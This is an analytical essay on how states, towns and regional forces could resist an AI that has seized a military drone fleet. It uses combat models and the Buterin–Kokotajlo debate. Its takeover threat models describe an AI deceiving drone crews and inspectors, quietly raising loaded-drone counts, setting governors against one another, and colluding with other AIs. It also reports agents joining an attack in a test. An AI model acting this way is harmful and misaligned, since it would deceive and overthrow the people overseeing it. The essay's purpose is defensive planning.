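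Other countries are also expanding counter-drone powers. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 that would let police shoot down drones, after drones disrupted Munich airport, as The Irish Times' *German police given new powers to shoot down drones* (2025) reports. C4ISRNet's *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) says officials fear attacks that cut off power to millions. The European Commission plans to study common rules and hopes to have them by 2030. Ukraine has gone furthest, inviting critical-infrastructure companies to join its air defense in November 2025, according to a headline in UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025).

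Few mayors would worry about prosecution during a takeover, but the law matters because it decides beforehand who owns the equipment and has practiced with it. If more people had access, private guards with guns and jammers would cause accidents, and some owners would use them against journalists or neighbors. Giving guns to trained guards at a few hundred power stations seems a reasonable risk, but letting anyone have a jammer does not.

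### What towns and households can do without permission

Physical barriers work regardless of a drone's codes or command link. A steel mesh stops a small drone or makes it explode before it reaches its target. Ukrainian towns near the front have hung nets over long stretches of road. The Congressional Budget Office puts the price of a mesh structure below $400,000 and considers it suitable for a hangar or bunker, but not a populated area. Storms damage the mesh, and several drones together can break through it. A town could cover a total of 20 transformers, water pumps and hospital entrances for at most $8 million, about a ninth of the cost of a fully defended base.

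Solid buildings protect people better than nets do. A small attack drone carries a few kilograms of explosive, which can kill people in a street or a car but does limited damage to a concrete basement. Shahed-type drones carry 50 kilograms or more and can wreck an apartment. Finland has shelters for about 4.8 million people out of a population of 5.6 million, because it has long required builders to include them in larger buildings. Few other countries could shelter most of their people, and adding shelters to existing buildings costs much more.

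Shelters help for hours or days, but an AI trying to force people to obey could attack power lines and food deliveries and wait. Local generators, wells and food stores would then protect people more than thicker walls.

Sensors may be the best purchase for a small town. In 2024 General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said Ukraine had almost 10,000 microphones on poles to track drones, at $400 to $500 each. The network cost about $5 million, little more than one Patriot missile. Microphones and cameras also avoid a legal problem, because they detect drones by sound or sight without intercepting radio signals. American surveillance laws may apply when police intercept a drone's signals, although the U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* argues that analyzing how a signal is sent, without reading its contents, is not eavesdropping.

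Mobile phone networks could do the same job on a larger scale. Engineers are testing ways to use ordinary phone masts as radar, and the European Commission is looking for countries and companies to try it (*Commission invites feedback on deploying cellular-based dual-use drone detection capacity*). Private operators own the masts, so the data could stay outside the military network, but only if the contracts let towns and journalists see it without going through a ministry.

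These sensors cannot stop drones, but they are useful because an AI that controlled the army's screens could not easily hide a launch from them. If the AI told the keyholders who can disable the drones remotely that the fleet was on an exercise, they could still learn from a town's microphones that 200 drones were heading for the parliament.

### What a failed defense can still achieve

A defense that eventually fails can still slow a takeover. Suppose people could still stop a captured fleet from any of 20 places, such as keyholders' offices and independent radio stations, and the AI needs ten hits to destroy each one. If nobody defends them, it needs 200 of the 2,000 drones it has ready. If the state gives each place 200 interceptors, 4,000 in all, and 80% of them stop a drone, the AI has to send 170 drones to each place to get ten through. For all 20 places it needs 3,400, which is 1,400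 more than it has ready.

The AI has only 2,000 drones ready, so it can destroy 11 of the places on the first day. The other nine survive that day, although the defense would have failed at any single place the AI chose. If deceived crews kept loading 2,000 drones a day, those nine would fall on the second day, so the defense would have delayed their loss by about a day.

Counter-drone defenses that delay a takeover by a day can give other safeguards time to work. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to his soldiers within two days of the generals' seizure of Algiers. In a day, drones that need daily permission to operate would lose it, and launch crews might learn whom they were working for. The delay would achieve nothing without such a broadcast, expiring permissions or crews willing to refuse orders.

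The AI could avoid the delay by having crews load 3,400 drones in advance, but that order would be unusual, and the crews or an inspector might ask why. A patient AI would instead raise the number of loaded drones over months and give a good military reason for each increase. The state would then have to add interceptors in proportion, or the legislature would have to limit how many drones may be loaded at once. The limit would cost far less than more interceptors, and a few inspectors with access to the depots could check compliance by counting the loaded drones.

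## Whether cities, smaller states or separate forces could hold out

A limit on loaded drones works only if someone outside the captured fleet can enforce it. If an AI controls the headquarters, the inspectors and interceptor crews may take its orders too. Vitalik Buterin proposes spreading the defense among many authorities, so that capturing one doesn't disable the rest.

### Buterin's three conditions

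In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin argues that a takeover attempt could at least partly fail under three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. It must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks that whether security stays local depends on choices governments make in the next few years. Some countries have centralized police forces and others have local ones, but new equipment could disrupt both arrangements. Governments might "all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data software to armies and police, or they might choose locally developed and open-source systems.

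He argues that better tools will eventually favor defenders over hackers. If everyone has AI that finds software flaws, developers can run it before they release a program. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts, and his trend line for falling error rates comes from a survey that an AI compiled, which is thin evidence. But his argument doesn't need every defense to be secure, as long as they don't all fail together. Fifty towns that each ran their own defense but bought the same counter-drone system would share its flaws.

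He wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with AI that runs on their own devices and works for them. A Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumors is an early example.

If all three conditions hold, he expects the risk of failure to deter the AI. He is aiming for "a bar much lower than clean victory", and he calls his arguments speculative.

### France against two superpowers

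In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a repost of Buterin's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that such defenses could keep the AI from winning with a single strike, but not that they could keep it from winning the war that follows. For example, even if France's power grid and networks resisted hacking, France would have to beat a huge force of drones and robots built in both the United States and China. He grants that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, but he still expects humans to be less skilled than the AI and in a worse position.

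They also disagree about who would build the defenses. Buterin assumes that the second-best AI is close behind the best one and works for people. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to have bought, absorbed or crushed its rivals by then. He fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he thinks that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

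Tom Davidson, lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that a six-month delay seems fine because factories and equipment take years to build. He is probably right about hardware. If output doubles every year, a rival that starts from the same size six months later has about 70% of the leader's output. But a six-month lead in planning or hacking could matter more than the 30% gap in output, and France would not start from the same size as the leader.

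Ukraine is the best real case of a smaller state holding out. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed soldiers, officials and civilians, conclude that its drones contributed significantly to halting the largest land invasion in Europe since 1945. US Army colonel Erik Davis points out that Ukraine can afford them with only the world's 57th-largest economy. But Ukraine buys parts from China, uses American satellites and receives European money. In Kokotajlo's example the AI controls both superpowers, so France would have to do without Chinese magnets and American satellites. Ukraine's record suggests that a small state with outside suppliers can hold out against a large neighbor, but it is much weaker evidence about France's chances in the scenario.

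### Separate forces inside one country

Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised a similar doubt in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that all the AI-run police forces in the United States together would be unlikely to match the national military. He suggested creating independence within the military instead. Different units could run on different AI systems, since the government may want several suppliers anyway.

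Kokotajlo replied that the United States could arm itself in a way that stayed safe even if all of its leading company's AIs were misaligned, but that it won't. He argued that doing so would slow the race with China, that officials would already have decided the AI was safe, and that the AI would lobby against the idea. His first reason applies even if the AI is not unusually persuasive, because separate systems cost more and work together less well in battle.

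A force's independence also depends on the law. American governors command their states' National Guard, but the president can take it over. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower then put the same soldiers under federal command and sent in Army paratroopers. An AI that issued orders in the president's name could use that power to take away a governor's force before it resisted. But Eisenhower was right to use the power in 1957, and in a country with ten independent armies, any of them could start a civil war. Regions could reduce that danger by buying mostly interceptors and sensors, which are much less useful for attacking a neighbor.

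### Ten small forces and one large one

How much numbers matter depends on how drones fight. The classic model comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who wrote during the First World War. Let F be the number of drones in the captured fleet and R the number that regional forces have. Each side loses drones at a rate set by how many enemy drones are firing at it:

dF/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −fF

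where r and f measure quality, meaning how many enemy drones one drone destroys in a given time. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, set out the standard result that fF² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of numbers but only in direct proportion to quality. If the two sides have equal quality and the fleet wins, it has √(F² − R²) drones left.

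Suppose the example state has ten regional forces with 5,000 drones each, as good as the 100,000 in the captured fleet. If the whole fleet attacks one region, it destroys 5,000 drones and loses about 125. After it has beaten all ten in turn, it still has

√(100,000² − 10 × 5,000²) ≈ 98,700.

If the ten forces unite, the fleet finishes with

√(100,000² − 50,000²) ≈ 86,600.

If the regions unite, the fleet's losses are about ten times as large, but the regions still lose everything. To fight the fleet to a draw, they would need drones four times as good if they fought together, or 40 times as good if the fleet met them one by one. A country with a tenth as many drones as the fleet would need drones 100 times as good, which is the arithmetic behind Kokotajlo's doubts about France.

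The ten regions can also get the better result by all fighting at the same time, each at home, because the AI then has to divide its fleet. If it sends 10,000 drones to each region, about 8,660 survive in each, or 86,600 in total. Slavík and Švígler's results imply that an even split is the best the AI can do if it has to destroy all ten forces at once. Agreeing on when to fight therefore helps the regions as much as merging their forces would. The AI would want to prevent that agreement, for instance by telling nine governors that the tenth is leading a rebellion.

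### Where drone warfare breaks the square law

Lanchester's model has no distances, so every drone can attack every enemy drone from the first minute. Randow, Allaire and colleagues at the US Military Academy at West Point consider this a basic weakness (*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws*, 2026). Small attack drones fly only 10 or 15 kilometers, so the example fleet could not concentrate 100,000 on one region without moving most of them by truck. Crews have loaded only 2,000 of the drones.

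The square law also assumes that the survivors keep shooting, but most attack drones and many interceptors can be used only once. If each regional drone destroys one enemy drone and itself, 50,000 of them cut the fleet from 100,000 to 50,000, whether the regions fight together or one by one. Under this rule, Lanchester's linear law, the regions' drones need only twice the quality of the fleet's for a draw. Randow and colleagues' model reduces to the linear law when the defending drones are single-use, have unlimited range and get no support from the ground.

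In one model, giving half of the defense's strength to fixed weapons let about 57% of the defending drones survive a one-for-one fight, instead of almost none. The model overstates the defense's chances because the attackers never fire on the fixed weapons, and its results are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, the linear law is the better guide to a contest between single-use drones, and a divided defense does much better under it.

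Two other models suggest that relying on a few excellent drones is risky. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), a simple calculation suggested that 21 defenders could handle a swarm of 50 attackers, but it let destroyed defenders go on influencing the attackers. Correcting this raised the number of defenders needed to about 52 or 65, depending on the model. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that when the defenders' weapons fall below a certain range, the attacking swarm is in effect 10 to 100 times larger, and better aim or faster fire would do little to save the defenders.

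Drones also tend to arrive in waves. Russia sent 728 drones and 13 missiles on the night of July 9, 2025, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, therefore prefers the equations that the US Navy captain Wayne Hughes wrote for missile battles between ships. In plain words,

units lost = (weapons on target − weapons intercepted) ÷ hits needed to destroy a unit.

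Hughes set out to show that navies should build fewer and more capable ships, but his equations led him to the opposite conclusion. A weaker fleet that is spread out can destroy a stronger one if it fires an effective first salvo.

The same equation shows that the ten regions would lose fewer drones to a first strike if they spread them out. Suppose ten hits wreck a storage site and nobody intercepts anything. If each region keeps its 5,000 drones in one depot, the AI can destroy all ten forces with 100 of its 2,000 ready drones. If each region spreads its drones evenly over 50 sites, a strike with all 2,000 wrecks 200 of the 500 sites and leaves 30,000 drones intact. Many of these sites could be barns and garages, so dispersal would cost far less than quadrupling the quality of every drone.

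In theory the regions could also strike first. If the captured fleet sits in 50 depots, protected evenly by the state's 4,000 interceptors with the usual 80% hit rate, wrecking every depot would take 3,700 drones, fewer than one region owns. But a governor would have to be certain of the capture, know where the depots are, have drones that can reach them, and be willing to bomb bases full of the country's own soldiers. The AI faces none of these obstacles, so it would probably fire first.

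Davis stresses that dispersed forces still have to gather troops to take or hold a place, and that gathered troops attract drones. Scattered regional forces could keep fighting for a long time but would struggle to retake a capital. The AI would face the same difficulty if it tried to occupy towns with robots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the growing difficulty of maneuver among the main effects of cheap precise weapons. That difficulty favors a side that only needs to hold out.

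### Whether the AIs would help one another

The same arithmetic applies to Finnveden's proposal of several AI systems in one military. Suppose four AIs each command 25,000 drones of equal quality. If one turns against the humans and three stay loyal, the loyal side wins under the square law with about 70,700 drones left. If two turn, the result is a draw, and if three turn, the humans lose, so the outcome depends on whether the AIs act together.

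Finnveden himself fears that AIs with entirely different histories might all be misaligned, and might then cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Abram Demski, another participant, added that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined one attack during a July test. Because those agents all came from a single developer, the test is weaker evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

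Davidson asked why a misaligned AI would side with other AIs when it could side with a group of people. Humans can make the first offer, and make it openly. A single AI that accepted could report all the others. He also thinks human promises would be easier to believe, because courts and contracts back them, while an AI planning a coup is lying and breaking the law as it makes its promises. Revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win, for much the same reason. Humans might not have to offer much, either, if an AI cares less about each additional share of resources. Another participant imagined an AI choosing between 80% of everything, offered by the humans, and a three-way split with its rivals.

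Finnveden favors offering such deals but doubts they would reliably work. He thinks the AIs would probably find some way to communicate, and they might not need to trust one another if each could arrange to hold some power after the takeover. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that humans would make one. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, considers any deal with a superintelligence worthless, because humans couldn't enforce it and the AI would break it once humans stopped being useful. Davidson conceded that very capable AIs would learn to make good deals with one another, while humans might not.

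Much of this depends on how capable the AIs are. Ruthenis's objection is hard to answer if they are superintelligent. If they have roughly human ability, people could check an accusation by opening a drone, reading a log or comparing an order with its paper copy, and Davidson's plan looks much better. A state that wants to use the plan should prepare in advance. Finnveden notes that a few individuals would find it difficult to give an AI rights that others are unlikely to reverse, so a legislature would have to pass the reward into law. The AIs would also need a way to reach inspectors without going through headquarters. The reward should depend on evidence that people can verify by hand, because otherwise a misaligned AI could accuse the loyal ones and let humans shut them down.

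### Winning, deterring and surviving

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to, because they are judging different aims. Winning means people keep or regain control of the country. Deterring means the AI decides not to attack. Surviving means enough people, equipment and communication remain after an attack for the survivors to organize.

Under either of Lanchester's laws, local forces could not be expected to defeat an entire captured national fleet. They could decide the outcome if much of the fleet stayed under government control. A few thousand regional drones would also matter a great deal if the AI commanded 200 ready drones and had disabled the rest.

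France has a better chance of deterring an AI than of defeating one, but only if the AI has something to lose. It built its nuclear forces during the Cold War on the principle that the weak can deter the strong. France could not defeat the Soviet Union, but it could inflict more damage than conquering France was worth. It still has a few hundred warheads, which Kokotajlo's example leaves out. They could threaten an AI's data centers and factories while the AI has only a few of these sites. But many of the sites are near American or Chinese cities, so striking them would kill many civilians. Cities and states without nuclear weapons could threaten only to withhold the workers, repairs and electricity the AI still needs from people.

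Local defense is best suited to survival. Shelters, wells, town microphones and scattered drones all work without a national headquarters. But Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that survivors who try to do anything would reveal themselves and be bombed, and that nobody in a bunker can build an economy to rival the one outside. Survivors can therefore put pressure on an AI only while it depends on human work. Once robots load the drones and run the power stations, the AI could ignore the survivors.

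Deterrence and survival both depend on the AI not having finished its buildup. The table assumes that the captured fleet's output doubles every year, that crews load 2% of it, and that the regions keep 50,000 drones at 500 sites.

| Time since output began to double | Captured fleet | Quality a united 50,000 needs for a draw (square law) | Sites left after the first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 4 times | 300 |
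| 1 year | 155,000 | 10 times | 190 |
| 2 years | 275,000 | 30 times | 0 |
| 3 years | 520,000 | 108 times | 0 |

The last sites become vulnerable to a single strike after about 22 months. If the fleet's output stayed flat, 144 sites would still survive after three years.

The regions would also need about 11 months to build 50,000 drones, assuming a plant as large as the state's original one and the same losses. If they started on the day the fleet's output began to double, they would have full protection for less than a year. An AI that persuaded crews to load 5% of the drones instead of 2% could wreck all 500 sites from the first day. The regions could therefore never safely stop building. They would have to add sites as fast as the fleet grows, unless the state capped both the fleet and the share of it that is loaded.

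How much a pause in the buildup helps depends on what people do with it. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty, because there would be more time to build defenses. Kokotajlo has also come to favor delay. According to Lawfare, his later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how policy could delay superintelligence.
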